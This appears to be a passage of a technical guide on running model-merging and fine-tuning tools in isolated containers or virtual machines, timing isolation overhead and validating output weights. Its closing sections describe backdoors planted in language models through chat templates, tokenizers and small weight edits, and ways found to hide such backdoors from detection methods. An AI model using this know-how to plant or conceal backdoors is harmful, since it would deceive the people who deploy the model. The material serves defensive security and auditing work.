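| Network-free container, no secrets | Needs an escape | Needs an escape or a path through the output files | The output folder; an escape for the rest |
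| Virtual machine or separate machine, no network or secrets | Needs a hypervisor escape, or is impossible if the machines never connect | Needs a hypervisor escape or a path through the output files | Needs a hypervisor escape or a hostile output file |

Removing secrets from the container reduces risk the most for the least work. It adds no run-time overhead, and a tool would then have to escape the container to steal the secrets. Cutting network access adds little protection when merging two public models, because the container holds nothing private to send, but it matters a great deal when fine-tuning on confidential data. Moving from a container to a virtual machine makes escapes rarer but still possible.

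### What isolation would have stopped in the 2026 cases

The following entries assess how well a container with no network access and no secrets would have protected against this year's package compromises. The assessments are inferred from the malware's reported behaviour, not from tests, and assume that the researcher installed the package in a disposable environment rather than on the host.

| Compromise | Stage that still succeeds | Stages that fail |
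|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | The malicious code starts | Finding the user's credentials, sending data out, keeping a background service after the container is gone |
| lightning, April | The import code starts | Downloading Bun, so the main script never runs unless the image already contains Bun |
| LiteLLM, October | The startup code runs | Finding the user's credentials, sending data out, checking GitHub for more code |
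| agent-framework, November | The startup code runs | Finding credential files, reading the variables of the user's other programs, requesting Azure tokens, sending data out |

A container with a network but no secrets would also have kept the workstation's credentials out of reach in all four cases. But the lightning script would still have run, and the October malware could have fetched whatever the attacker published next. If the container had held a Hugging Face token, the agent-framework malware could have stolen it. None of the four reportedly relied on a kernel flaw, so a virtual machine would have protected the workstation no better than a container without a network.

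The risk from flaws in model tools depends largely on the download step, which left out pickle files and Python code. These entries, too, are inferred from the published descriptions.

| Flaw | Stage blocked |
|---|---|
| Axolotl, CVE-2026-86169 | Loading: the Python files are not on the disk, and the tool can't fetch them |
| LLaMA-Factory, CVE-2026-58116 | Access: strangers can't reach the browser interface. Loading: a local model has no Python files |
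| LLaMA-Factory, CVE-2025-53002 | Access, as above. Loading: the download leaves out value_head.bin |
| LLaMA-Factory, CVE-2025-46567 | Theft and sending only: the script needs .bin files, so a crafted one would still run its code |
| LMDeploy, vLLM and Diffusers | Loading, for the same reason as Axolotl |
| Transformers, files from Trax | Loading, if the download leaves the file out; otherwise theft and sending |

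Isolation helps most with the Baichuan conversion script, because no choice of files avoids the risk. The researcher could run the script in a separate container, convert the result to safetensors and use only that file afterwards. `--network none` also blocks access to LLaMA-Factory's browser interface, so the researcher has to start the job from the command line.

### What remains in the best setup

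Suppose the researcher runs the merge on a separate machine with no network and nothing to steal. Four risks are left.

- The tool can still write bad weights, by accident or on purpose, however strong the barrier is.
- The output can carry an attack to whoever opens it. The folder may contain a pickle file, remote model code or a symbolic link to a private file. A virtual disk is riskier than a folder, because the host's kernel has to interpret its file system, which the guest could have damaged deliberately. Google Cloud lists file-system code such as ext4 among the parts outside a sandbox that an attacker can target. Opening the disk in a second disposable virtual machine avoids this.
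- A faulty or hostile tool can waste the run. An RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts, so twenty lost hours use at most 9 kilowatt-hours for the card, which costs a few dollars. The lost day usually matters more. A time limit on the command and a look at the first results keep the loss small.
- Nobody can rule out an unknown escape. PwnEscape was in the kernel for 18 years before its discovery. On a separate machine an escape gains the attacker very little, which is the strongest argument for using one.

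### Choosing by what is at stake

A researcher can choose by asking what an escape would cost and picking the cheapest setup that fits:

| What an attacker could reach after an escape | Reasonable setup |
|---|---|
| Public models on a machine with no logins, which the owner can reinstall in an hour | An ordinary container, or none |
| A personal workstation with the usual passwords and keys | Network-free container without secrets, on a patched host |
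| The same workstation, for a job that needs the GPU | The same container, with gVisor if it supports the driver |
| Confidential weights or training data | Network-free container on a machine that holds nothing else, or a virtual machine |
| Keys to published packages, company servers or other people's data | A separate machine, or a virtual machine without network or shared folders |

A rough calculation supports the middle rows. Suppose a person who edits models has a 1 in 100 chance per year of running hostile code, and 1 in 20 such programs can escape from a patched container. Both numbers are guesses. A container that takes two hours to set up is worth it if a full compromise would mean losing more than 200 hours of work. A virtual machine that takes four hours more guards against an escape from the container, which has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year. It is worth the extra time only if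 the loss would exceed 8,000 hours, or over four years of full-time work.

Few individuals stand to lose that much, but someone who can publish a popular package might cause a loss that large. If a tenth of the 119,000 downloads of LiteLLM's March malware had each wasted an hour of someone's time, the total would be 11,900 hours. The threshold also depends heavily on the second guess, and would drop to 800 hours if AI tools made escapes so easy that half of malicious packages carried one.

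By the same arithmetic, strong isolation isn't worthwhile on a low-value machine, such as a rented server that holds two public Qwen models, has no cloud permissions and will be deleted by the evening. After a successful attack there, the researcher would have to repeat the merge, which takes perhaps two hours. At a 1 in 100 chance, the expected loss is about a minute, which is less time than it takes to type the container's options or configure GPU passthrough. Extra layers can even do harm if they take time away from testing the merged model. It is still worth deleting the server promptly, so that nobody can use it to attack others, and copying back only the files that the merge should have produced. This reasoning no longer applies once somebody logs in to Hugging Face on that server to upload the result, because the machine then holds a write token.

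## Measuring isolated and unisolated runs

Isolation can affect every run, so a researcher may want to know whether it slows the edit, whether it changes the edited weights, and how much an observer can learn about the tool. Answering the first question requires run times, the second requires the tensors, and the third requires logs. For example, a quantising tool that silently falls back on different calibration text can finish in the same time but write different weights.

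### How much time isolation costs

An ordinary Docker container barely slows a workload while the GPU is working. *Containers Are (Almost) Free* (Kościowski, Proficz and Czarnul, 2026) compared Docker, virtual machines and bare metal (no isolation) on a server with eight Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 cards. The three workloads were training an image classifier, running a text model and detecting objects in images. Each ran ten times at each of 20 GPU power limits. Docker was 0.03 percent slower than bare metal on average but slightly faster in two of the three workloads, so the difference is probably noise.

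This result is relevant to fine-tuning and to scoring candidates in a search, but it does not cover start-up time, which can matter more for short jobs. In *Performance vs Portability in Heterogeneous HPC Environments*, Macernis (2026) ran a chemistry program on a computing cluster with and without Podman, using only CPUs. A calculation took 349 seconds when run directly and 355 in the container, but preparing the 17 GB image added another six minutes. Images of that size are common, and *ML in a Box* (2026) reports a median of 17.25 GB for training containers. The delay should be far shorter on a workstation that already has the image unpacked. Kościowski and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which containers started in about 40 milliseconds and virtual machines in 49 to 59 seconds.

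The example merge uses only the processor and the disk. Its container runs on the same kernel as other programs and reads the models from a mounted folder, so the merge should run nearly as fast as it would outside the container.

gVisor, which puts a second kernel between the container and the host, has less even costs. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, calculations and memory access run at normal speed, while system calls and many file operations take longer. The guide's measurements come from an old Linux release and mostly from gVisor's slowest mode, so they probably overstate today's cost. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare, puts gVisor's overhead for sequential file reads at about 20 to 40 percent. If a disk delivers 2 GB per second, reading the merge's 32.8 GB of input takes 16 seconds, and gVisor would add three to seven.

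For GPU work, gVisor claims "negligible overhead" because it forwards commands to the driver with little processing, but its page on GPU support gives no measurement. In *nvproxy*, a proposed change to gVisor's code, luiscape reports that copying 1 GB from the GPU to ordinary memory ran at 10.8 GB per second in a normal container but only 5.1 under gVisor. The cause was a Linux setting, `shmem_enabled=always`, which made gVisor's memory use large pages that the Nvidia driver handled slowly. The proposed fix restored the rate to 10.7 GB per second. Linux normally leaves `shmem_enabled` off, and `cat /sys/kernel/mm/transparent_hugepage/shmem_enabled` shows the current value in brackets.

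Both claims can be true, because the slowdown affects only copying. Moving 16.4 GB of finished weights off the GPU would take 3.2 seconds instead of 1.5, a negligible difference after hours of training. A search that did this for 175 candidates would lose five minutes. But a fine-tuning tool that saves GPU memory by copying the same amount to ordinary memory at each of 10,000 training steps would lose almost five hours.

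Measurements of virtual machines with GPU passthrough vary much more. In *MaLV-OS*, Bitchebe and Balmau (2025) trained three models on a server with eight Nvidia V100 GPUs, both directly and in a virtual machine. They limited the direct runs to the virtual machine's 64 processor cores and 256 GB of memory, and used the same data and code for both. Training took 13 percent longer in the virtual machine on average, and 37 percent longer in the worst case, when a model that segments medical scans used all eight GPUs. The processor has to prepare those scans before the GPUs can use them, and it became the bottleneck as more GPUs shared the training. With eight GPUs, the GPUs were also busy 27 percent less of the time on average in the virtual machine.

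Kościowski and colleagues found a larger average slowdown of 21 percent. The slowdown was 4 percent for object detection, 29 percent for the text model and 31 percent for training the image classifier. But they ran eight virtual machines at once, each with eight virtual cores, on two processors with 20 physical cores in total. Competition for those cores may explain part of the slowdown, and a researcher running one virtual machine would not have that competition.

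Configuration can remove most of the slowdown. In *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development*, Gershon, Seelam and colleagues (2024) report that virtual machines performed poorly with default settings but were at most 5 percent slower than bare metal after tuning. Their changes included using larger memory pages and telling the virtual machine which memory and devices are close to which processor. After tuning, a translation model trained on 140,000 words per second, compared with 147,000 on bare metal.

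Here is what these averages would mean for a twenty-hour fine-tuning run, if they carried over to it:

| Setup | Measured slowdown | Added time in 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Docker (Kościowski and colleagues) | 0.03% | 22 seconds |
| Tuned virtual machine (Gershon and colleagues) | up to 5% | up to 1 hour |
| Virtual machine (Bitchebe and Balmau) | 13% | 2 hours 36 minutes |
| Eight virtual machines at once (Kościowski and colleagues) | 21% | 4 hours 15 minutes |

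Text usually needs less CPU preprocessing than medical scans, so the lower figures are more plausible for fine-tuning on text with one GPU. However, the text model's 29 percent is a reason not to rely on this inference.

A search spends most of its time running models. *Impact of GPU Virtualization on LLM Inference Performance* (Pan, 2026) gives preliminary results for language models in a virtual machine. The time to the first token, which is mostly prompt processing, grew by 1.9 to 18.2 percent, while generating the rest of the text hardly slowed. Multiple-choice tests consist mainly of prompt processing, so the larger slowdown would apply to them. The virtual machine performed much worse with two GPUs, because the cards could not exchange data directly and the transfer rate fell from 14 to 1.2 GB per second.

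### Designing a fair timing test

Published figures come from other hardware and other jobs, so a researcher who needs a precise answer has to measure their own runs. In *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines*, Gurramkonda, Malla and colleagues (2026) found that some earlier comparisons had timed a prepared container against a virtual machine that still had to boot. They recommend using identical hardware, setting equal processor and memory allowances, repeating trials and distinguishing clearly between cold and warm starts.

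The unisolated runs expose the machine to the tool, so the whole test belongs on a spare computer with no logins or private data. For a container, the procedure is:

1. **Use the same software in both conditions.** `docker export` writes a container's files to an archive. The researcher unpacks it into a folder and starts the tool there with `chroot`, which makes a program treat that folder as the root of the file system. Both conditions then use the same Python and the same packages.
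2. **Match the resources.** Starting the unisolated run through `systemd-run --scope -p MemoryMax=16G -p MemorySwapMax=0` gives it the container's memory limit.
3. **Start from the same disk state.** Linux keeps recently read files in memory, so a second run can load the models faster than the first. Running `sync; echo 3 | sudo tee /proc/sys/vm/drop_caches` before each run clears these files.
4. **Run in pairs.** Each pair consists of one isolated and one unisolated run, close together in time, with a coin toss deciding which goes first. Otherwise a warming GPU or a background update could affect one condition more than the other.
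5. **Time each phase from the host.** The phases are start-up, loading, editing and saving.

Step 2 matters because Docker's memory limit includes files that Linux keeps in memory for the container. A container limited to 16 GB can't keep all 32.8 GB of the merge's inputs in memory, but a program with no memory limit on a large workstation can. Without steps 2 and 3, repeated isolated merges would look slow for a reason unrelated to containers.

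Many repetitions are practical for very short operations. *GPU-Virt-Bench* (VG and PS, 2025) discards ten warm-up runs and then measures 100. That is impractical for a job that takes 40 minutes, but five pairs of isolated and unisolated runs can be enough if the times are steady.

### A worked example

The following times are invented. They represent a short fine-tuning job, in minutes.

| Pair | Unisolated | Isolated | Difference |
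|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.1 | 40.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 40.4 | 41.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 39.8 | 40.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 40.2 | 41.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 40.0 | 40.9 | 0.9 |
| Mean | 40.1 | 40.9 | 0.8 |

The analysis uses only the last column. The standard deviation of the five differences, *s*, is 0.122 minutes. A 95 percent confidence interval for the mean difference is

mean ± t · s / √n = 0.8 ± 2.776 · 0.122 / √5 = 0.8 ± 0.15

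where n is the number of pairs and 2.776 is the value of Student's t distribution for five pairs. Isolation therefore added between about 0.65 and 0.95 minutes, or roughly 2 percent of the running time. The calculation assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve, which five values are too few to check.

Pairing the runs made the estimate more precise. Treating the ten run times as two unrelated groups would give an interval from 0.5 to 1.1 minutes, twice as wide as the paired interval, because the drift from one pair to the next would add to the uncertainty.

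The researcher should time each phase separately, because the total times alone don't show what caused the extra 0.8 minutes. A slower container start would add the same 48 seconds to a twenty-hour run, but training steps that were each 2 percent slower would add 24 minutes.

Comparing one direct run with one container run would be unreliable for many jobs. In Macernis's longer test, direct runs on one machine took from 2 hours 54 minutes to 3 hours 23 minutes, and container runs took from 3 hours 3 minutes to 3 hours 19 minutes. Depending on which two runs someone picked, the container could look anywhere from 25 minutes slower to 20 minutes faster.

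### How isolation can change the weights

A container can change the files, versions and settings that the tool finds, though not the arithmetic itself. Several of these changes affect the output without causing an error.

**Offline fallbacks.** A tool that fails to download something may stop or continue with a substitute. A quantising tool might use a small built-in text sample when it can't fetch its usual calibration text. It would then round the weights differently, and the only sign might be one warning in a long log.

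**Different library versions.** The container image has fixed library versions, while the host may have newer ones with different defaults. *TOPLOC* (2025), a method for verifying the output of language models, notes that the CUDA version determines which GPU routines a program uses, and that these can give slightly different numbers. Version differences can also distort timing tests. *HPC Containers for EBRAINS* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2026) found that a brain simulation ran 12 to 19 percent slower on GPUs in a container, although communication between GPUs within one machine was within 1.3 percent of normal. The container had CUDA 12.2, while the two host systems had 12.4 and 13.0. The study did not test the effect of this difference, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown came from the container.

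A program on the host may use an older copy of a dataset from the user's cache, or a copy that an earlier experiment filtered. A new container has an empty cache, so it uses the copy from the connected phase.

**Automatic batch sizes.** Some tools choose the largest batch of examples that fits in the GPU's free memory. They may choose a larger batch in a virtual machine that has the whole GPU to itself than on a desktop, where the session uses some of the memory. With 10,000 training examples, a batch size of 8 gives 1,250 weight updates and a batch size of 16 gives 625, so the two runs produce clearly different models. Setting the same batch size by hand for both runs prevents this.

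In many of these cases the unisolated run is the unusual one, because it uses files left in the user's account. Besides cached data, it can load packages from `~/.local` or a saved configuration for Accelerate, the Hugging Face library that distributes training across devices. Someone else following the same instructions would not have those files. Isolation can therefore make a result easier to reproduce.

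### Why identical GPU runs can differ

Even with the same files and settings, two runs on a GPU can give different weights. Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions matters. The merge's number type, bfloat16, keeps eight significant binary digits and can't represent 257. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256 after rounding, so:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

GPUs normally add with more digits than this, which makes the errors smaller but does not remove them.

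A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads and then combines the partial results. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a study of image generators, gives two reasons why the order of combination can change from run to run. In atomic operations, threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. In autotuning, a library tries several algorithms at the start and keeps the fastest, so a small difference in timing can change its choice. Batch size can also change how the GPU combines the partial sums, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026).

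*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) states that matrix multiplication on one device typically gives the same result every time, but that two different GPU models may use different routines. A researcher should therefore do the isolated and unisolated runs on the same card, and repeat them to measure how much the tool's results vary.

Training magnifies tiny differences because each update starts from the weights that the previous one left. *Reproducible by Seed?* cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the starting weights led to vastly different final models. PyTorch's `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` setting selects repeatable routines where they exist and otherwise stops with an error. Repeatable routines can be slower. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that one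 set, which fixes the order of addition whatever the batch size, reduces matrix multiplication speed by about 20 percent.

The example merge should not have this problem. Each new weight comes from only two numbers, and a + b always equals b + a, even with rounding. Repeated merges with the same software should therefore be bit-for-bit identical, and any difference is a reason to investigate.

### Comparing the outputs

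Testing whether isolation changed the weights requires repeated runs in each condition, because a difference between one isolated run and one unisolated run could come from ordinary variation between runs of the tool.

The researcher checks the inputs against the manifest, fixes the batch size and random seed, and runs the tool three times in each condition from the same image. This gives six pairs of outputs from the same condition and nine pairs from different conditions. If two weight files have different SHA-256 hashes, the following script shows which tensors differ. The script should run in a clean container without the tool, because hostile code in the tool's image could tamper with the comparison.

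```python
import sys, torch
from pathlib import Path
from safetensors import safe_open

def index(folder):
    found = {}
    for path in Path(folder).glob("*.safetensors"):
        with safe_open(path, framework="pt") as f:
            found.update({name: path for name in f.keys()})
    return found

def read(path, name):
    with safe_open(path, framework="pt") as f:
        return f.get_tensor(name)

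a, b = index(sys.argv[1]), index(sys.argv[2])
print("In only one model:", sorted(a.keys() ^ b.keys()))
for name in sorted(a.keys() & b.keys()):
    x, y = read(a[name], name), read(b[name], name)
    if x.dtype != y.dtype or x.shape != y.shape:
        print(name, "has another type or shape")
    elif not torch.equal(x, y):
        d = x.float() - y.float()
        print(name, (d.norm() / x.float().norm()).item())
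```

For each tensor that differs, the script prints the size of the difference relative to the size of the tensor. A value of 0.001 means a difference of about a tenth of a percent. The pattern across all the pairs matters more than any one value:

| Same condition | Different conditions | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Identical | Isolation did not change the weights |
| Identical | Different | Something systematic changed, such as a version, a file or a setting |
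| Different | Different by a similar amount | The tool varies on its own, and the test shows no effect of isolation |
| Different | Different by clearly more | Isolation probably changed something besides the tool's own variation |

Fine-tuned models often fall into the third row, in which case the researcher has to compare their behavior. An evaluation program outside the tool should score them, because the tool may report its own score incorrectly or use different test questions when offline. The batch size and the GPU should stay the same here too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how the probabilities that language models assign to the next piece of text vary across batch sizes and GPU types. According to *Reproducible by Seed?*, this variation can occur even when the generated text stays the same.

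A small difference in score between the isolated and unisolated models may be due to chance. On 1,000 questions, a model that scores 66 percent has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Comparing the models' answers question by question can detect smaller differences. Suppose that on 30 of the 1,000 questions only one model is right, the isolated one on 12 and the unisolated one on 18. Thirty coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven about 36 percent of the time, so this result would not be evidence that isolation harmed the model.

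### What blocked connections and file traces show

A log of a program's system calls shows which files it tried to open, which programs it started and which addresses it tried to contact, even if every attempt failed. The merge container runs under a user ID that nothing else on the host uses, so under ordinary Docker the host's audit system can pick out its calls:

```
sudo auditctl -a always,exit -F arch=b64 \
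  -S connect,openat,execve -F uid=10001 -k merge
```

After the run, `sudo ausearch -k merge -i` prints the records. The tool can't edit this log without escaping from the container. Logging slows the run, so it should be off during timing tests.

Many records have innocent explanations:

| Record | Possible innocent reason | Possible hostile reason |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup or outside connection | Update check, usage report or missing file | Sending data or fetching more code |
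| Opening `.cache/huggingface/token` | Hugging Face's library looks for a login | Token theft |
| Opening `.aws/credentials` | A cloud-storage library looks for a login | Credential theft |
| Opening `.ssh/id_ed25519` | None for a local merge | Credential theft |
| Opening `/proc/N/environ` for other processes | A system monitor | Theft of environment variables, as in the agent-framework attack |
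| Starting another program | Hardware detection or compiling GPU code | Running a payload, as with Bun in the lightning attack |

A blocked connection attempt shows less than a successful one because a program normally looks up a domain name before it connects, and the lookup fails without a network. The log then often contains only the name server's address, not the site the program was trying to reach. To record domain names, the researcher can connect the container to an internal Docker network with a name server that logs every request and answers none. The recorded names still need checking, since the March LiteLLM malware used a domain that looked like the project's own.

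Blocking also prevents the observer from seeing what the code would have done next. With the lightning payload, the observer would have seen only one failed download, which looks much like an update check. Running the payload on a disposable machine with decoy credentials and a network would show more, but the code could also attack other computers from there. Malware analysts do this kind of work, but few people who edit models need to.

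File traces show that a tool read the input weights and wrote an output file, but not what it did to the weights in between.

### What thirty clean runs prove

Suppose a researcher logs 30 runs and finds nothing suspicious. If each run has the same probability *p* of a suspicious event, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still gives at least a 5 percent chance of a clean record is the 95 percent upper bound:

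(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 30 runs, the exact bound is 9.5 percent and the approximation is 10 percent, so the researcher can't rule out that the event happens in about one in ten runs. Lowering the bound to 1 percent takes 300 clean runs, or 200 hours at 40 minutes each. The bound is valid only if the log records every event. If it records only half of them, the bound after 30 clean runs is about 20 percent.

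This method suits faults that occur at random, such as an occasional crash or a corrupted file. Malware seldom acts at random. For example, code set to activate on 1 January will do nothing in 30 runs in December, but may act in every run after that. The 30 runs provide little more evidence than a single run would, because they all took place under the same condition.

Other code acts only in certain surroundings, like the lightning script, which checks for Russian settings. Malware could also check for signs of isolation, such as a missing network card, an empty home directory or the variable `HF_HUB_OFFLINE`. Clean isolated runs would then be no evidence of how the tool behaves on an ordinary workstation.

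Varying the date, language, user name and installed packages between runs makes it more likely that any hostile code will be triggered, but nobody can try every trigger. A clean record is therefore no reason to remove the isolation, though one clearly hostile event is enough reason to stop using the tool.

### What a report of the run should state

Readers need enough detail about an isolated run to repeat it and judge the claims. Failed and discarded runs also belong in the report. Macernis included a container run that took almost ten hours, while others of the same kind finished in under three. Averages alone would not have shown that a run could take that long.

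| Subject | Facts to state |
|---|---|
| Tool and inputs | Release and commit, image identifier, and the manifest with its hashes |
| Machine | Processor, memory, GPU, and versions of the kernel, GPU driver and container software |
| Isolation | All container options, the output of `docker inspect`, and the results of the acceptance tests |
| Unisolated condition | How the tool ran, and everything that differed from the isolated runs |
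| Settings | Batch size, random seed, number type, and any fallback or warning in the log |
| Runs | Number in each condition, their order and dates, cold or warm start, and every failure |
| Speed | Each run's time by phase, the mean difference and its confidence interval |
| Weights | Differences within and between conditions, and scores from a program outside the tool |
| Observation | What the log recorded, what it could not record, and every unexplained attempt |
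| Clean runs | Their number, the 3/n bound, and which dates and surroundings they covered |
| Raw data | Where to find the scripts, times and logs, after removal of any secrets |

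## Checking the edited weights before using them

The output folder is the one path out of the container that the researcher leaves open on purpose. Its contents will end up on a machine with logins and a network connection, and on other people's machines if the researcher publishes the model. A malicious tool that couldn't steal anything during the merge can still leave an attack in the folder for later, so the researcher should treat the contents as untrusted.

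### Exporting the files

The container has to stop first, so that it can't change the files during the checks. The rehearsal merge with the 0.6B models shows which file names mergekit normally writes. On the host, this command lists everything else in the folder:

```
find merged -mindepth 1 ! \( -type f \( \
  -name 'model*.safetensors' -o -name model.safetensors.index.json \
  -o -name config.json -o -name generation_config.json \
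  -o -name 'tokenizer*.json' -o -name special_tokens_map.json \
  -o -name added_tokens.json -o -name vocab.json \
  -o -name merges.txt -o -name chat_template.jinja \
  -o -name README.md -o -name mergekit_config.yml \) \)
```

The command should print nothing. The permitted names leave out pickle and Python files, which can run code when someone loads the model, and `-type f` rules out links and subfolders. If a tool can write only pickle files, the researcher can convert them to safetensors in another container, also with no network access, and export the result.

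The weights then go into a quarantine folder, from which no other program loads models. Every other file comes from the original download:

```
mkdir quarantine
cp merged/model*.safetensors merged/model.safetensors.index.json \
  inputs/Qwen3-8B/{config,generation_config}.json \
  inputs/Qwen3-8B/{tokenizer,tokenizer_config,vocab}.json \
  inputs/Qwen3-8B/merges.txt quarantine/
(cd quarantine && sha256sum *) > quarantine.sha256
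```

This works because a plain merge changes neither the architecture nor the vocabulary. Other edits need new settings. Removing layers, for example, changes the layer count in config.json. The researcher then has to use the tool's version of the file, after comparing it with the original:

```
diff <(jq -S . inputs/Qwen3-8B/config.json) \
     <(jq -S . merged/config.json)
```

Every difference between the original and edited files should follow from the edit. A new library version number is harmless, but a new `auto_map` entry is a reason to stop. That entry specifies which Python file defines the model, and the file can be in another repository. Deleting Python files from the folder is not enough, because a program that allows remote code could download the file again.

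### Tokenizer and chat template

This script shows whether the difference in size between the two Qwen tokenizer files matters:

```python
import json, sys

def rules(path):
    m = json.load(open(path, encoding="utf-8"))["model"]
    merges = [x if isinstance(x, str) else " ".join(x)
              for x in m["merges"]]
    return m["vocab"], merges

print(rules(sys.argv[1]) == rules(sys.argv[2]))
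```

`True` means both files have the same vocabulary and the same rules for joining characters into tokens. The file sizes can still differ because some versions of the tokenizer software store each rule as a pair and others as a single string. Special tokens are in a separate list, `added_tokens`, which is short enough to read.

Merging models with different vocabularies is riskier, because the tool has to construct embeddings for tokens that one model lacks. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) describes an attack on this step. The model supplying the tokenizer passes the usual quality checks, but in one example the model receiving it answered an ordinary prompt by repeating a single token 256 times.

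The chat template needs the closest reading because it is a small program that runs on every request and can add instructions the user never sees. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered only the templates of eighteen models, so that when a question contained a certain ordinary phrase, the template added a hidden instruction to answer wrongly. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90 to 15 percent when the phrase was present, but stayed within about two percentage points of normal otherwise. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the altered files the researchers uploaded. *BadTemplate* (2026) independently describes a similar attack.

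The hidden block took up fewer than ten lines in templates that can run to hundreds, so a quick look could easily miss it. Fogel and colleagues suggest comparing the template line by line with the one the model's developer published. They consider this impractical for companies that customise their templates, because every legitimate change would also be flagged. A researcher who has not changed the template doesn't have that problem, and any difference is a reason to stop. Conversion to GGUF, a format that packs a whole model into one file, puts the template in a field named `tokenizer.chat_template` inside the weight file. The researcher has to extract it before comparing.

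### Validating the safetensors header

Hugging Face requires the tensors in a safetensors file to fill the data section without gaps, which prevents a file from also being valid in another format. Tensors may not overlap, no name may appear twice, and the header may not exceed 100 MB. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) found that an early version of the library did not sufficiently check the header against the size of the data section.

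Other programs that read the format may still be less strict, so it is worth checking the files separately. This script uses only Python's standard library:

```python
import json, math, struct, sys
from pathlib import Path

SIZE = {"BF16": 2, "F16": 2, "F32": 4}

def unique(pairs):
    assert len(dict(pairs)) == len(pairs), "duplicate name"
    return dict(pairs)

for path in sorted(Path(sys.argv[1]).glob("*.safetensors")):
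    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        n = struct.unpack("<Q", f.read(8))[0]
        assert n <= 100_000_000, "header too long"
        head = json.loads(f.read(n), object_pairs_hook=unique)
    print(path.name, head.pop("__metadata__", {}))
    end = 0
    for name, t in sorted(head.items(),
                          key=lambda item: item[1]["data_offsets"]):
        start, stop = t["data_offsets"]
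        size = math.prod(t["shape"]) * SIZE[t["dtype"]]
        assert start == end and stop - start == size, name
        end = stop
    assert 8 + n + end == path.stat().st_size, "extra bytes"
```

The script also prints the metadata field, which can hold any text, including a stolen key. Normally it contains little more than `{'format': 'pt'}`.

### Comparing the tensors with the original

A header can be valid even if every number in the file is wrong. The comparison script from the section on measurement also works here, with the original model as its first folder and the quarantine folder as its second. It lists missing and extra tensors, changed shapes and changed number types. For each tensor with different values, it prints the relative change:

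r = ‖W_new − W_old‖ / ‖W_old‖

The norm ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Take a tensor with four numbers:

- W_old = (2, −1, 0, 2), so ‖W_old‖ = √(4 + 1 + 0 + 4) = 3
- W_new = (2.1, −1, 0.2, 1.8), so the difference is (0.1, 0, 0.2, −0.2) and its norm is √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3

The relative change is 0.3 / 3 = 0.1, or 10 percent. A result of `nan` or `inf` usually means that the new tensor contains invalid numbers.

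How much the comparison reveals depends on the edit:

| Edit | Tensors that should change | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Format conversion without quantising | None, though names may change | All values are identical |
| Targeted edit | A few named matrices | Everything else is identical |
| LoRA | The matrices named in the settings | Everything else is identical |
| Pruning to zero | The pruned matrices | Remaining weights are unchanged, unless the method adjusts them |
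| Quantising by simple rounding | Nearly all large matrices | Each value moved by no more than half a rounding step |
| Linear merge | Nearly all | Recompute the result |
| Full fine-tuning | Nearly all | Only the size and pattern of the changes |

The check is weak for full fine-tuning because a harmful change can hide among thousands of legitimate ones. A linear merge also changes nearly everything, but its correct result is known. The researcher can keep the `index` and `read` functions from the comparison script and replace the rest with this:

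```python
a, b, m = (index(folder) for folder in sys.argv[1:4])
print("Missing or extra:", sorted(a.keys() ^ m.keys()))
for name in sorted(a.keys() & m.keys()):
    want = (0.5 * read(a[name], name).float()
            + 0.5 * read(b[name], name).float()).bfloat16()
    if not torch.equal(want, read(m[name], name)):
        print(name, "differs")
```

If no tensor is missing, extra or different, mergekit did exactly what the configuration file specified and added nothing else to the weights. A tool that rounds at a different step may produce values that differ in the last digit, in which case the researcher can save and publish the recomputed tensors instead. For a merge this simple, twenty lines of code could replace the tool. Checking a fine-tuned model this way would require repeating the training, and even then two GPU runs may not match when nobody has tampered with either.

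### Planted behaviour

A model with a backdoor usually behaves harmfully only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Inserting a backdoor can require changing very few parameters. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) made the model Phi-2 produce a chosen word in response to a trigger by changing about 5,600 parameters (0.0002 percent of the total), which took less than six minutes. On eight test prompts without the trigger, the model's most likely next token never changed.

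A comparison with the original would have exposed that edit, because only two tensors differed. Fine-tuning gives much better cover. Tanveer also compared three altered copies of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters:

| Edit | Tensors changed | Share of parameters in those tensors | Largest outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted edit with a backdoor | 3 | 2.35% | 20.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a backdoor | 196 | 87.7% | 14.6 |
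| Harmless fine-tuning | 196 | 87.7% | 14.1 |

The weight test flagged all three. The size and location of the changes did not distinguish the harmless fine-tune from the one with the backdoor, because they were almost the same in both.

Newer methods are designed to interpret weight changes. *Watch the Weights* (2025) reports that the strongest directions in the weight difference between a fine-tuned model and its base correlate with newly learned behaviours. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translate such directions into ranked lists of words. If a backdoor trigger makes a model talk about whales, for example, "whale" should appear near the top. Their best method ranked a word related to the backdoor among the first ten in 11 of 12 tests on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

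That result is promising, but Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which word to look for, unlike a researcher checking an unknown model. They also found ways around every method they tested. Training the model to behave normally on ordinary text hid the backdoor from methods that compare activations or outputs, and reordering the model's hidden units hid it from methods that compare weights. No single method withstood both. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) proposes an audit that never runs the suspect model, but the auditor needs about five clean fine-tunes of the same base model for comparison, which few individuals have.

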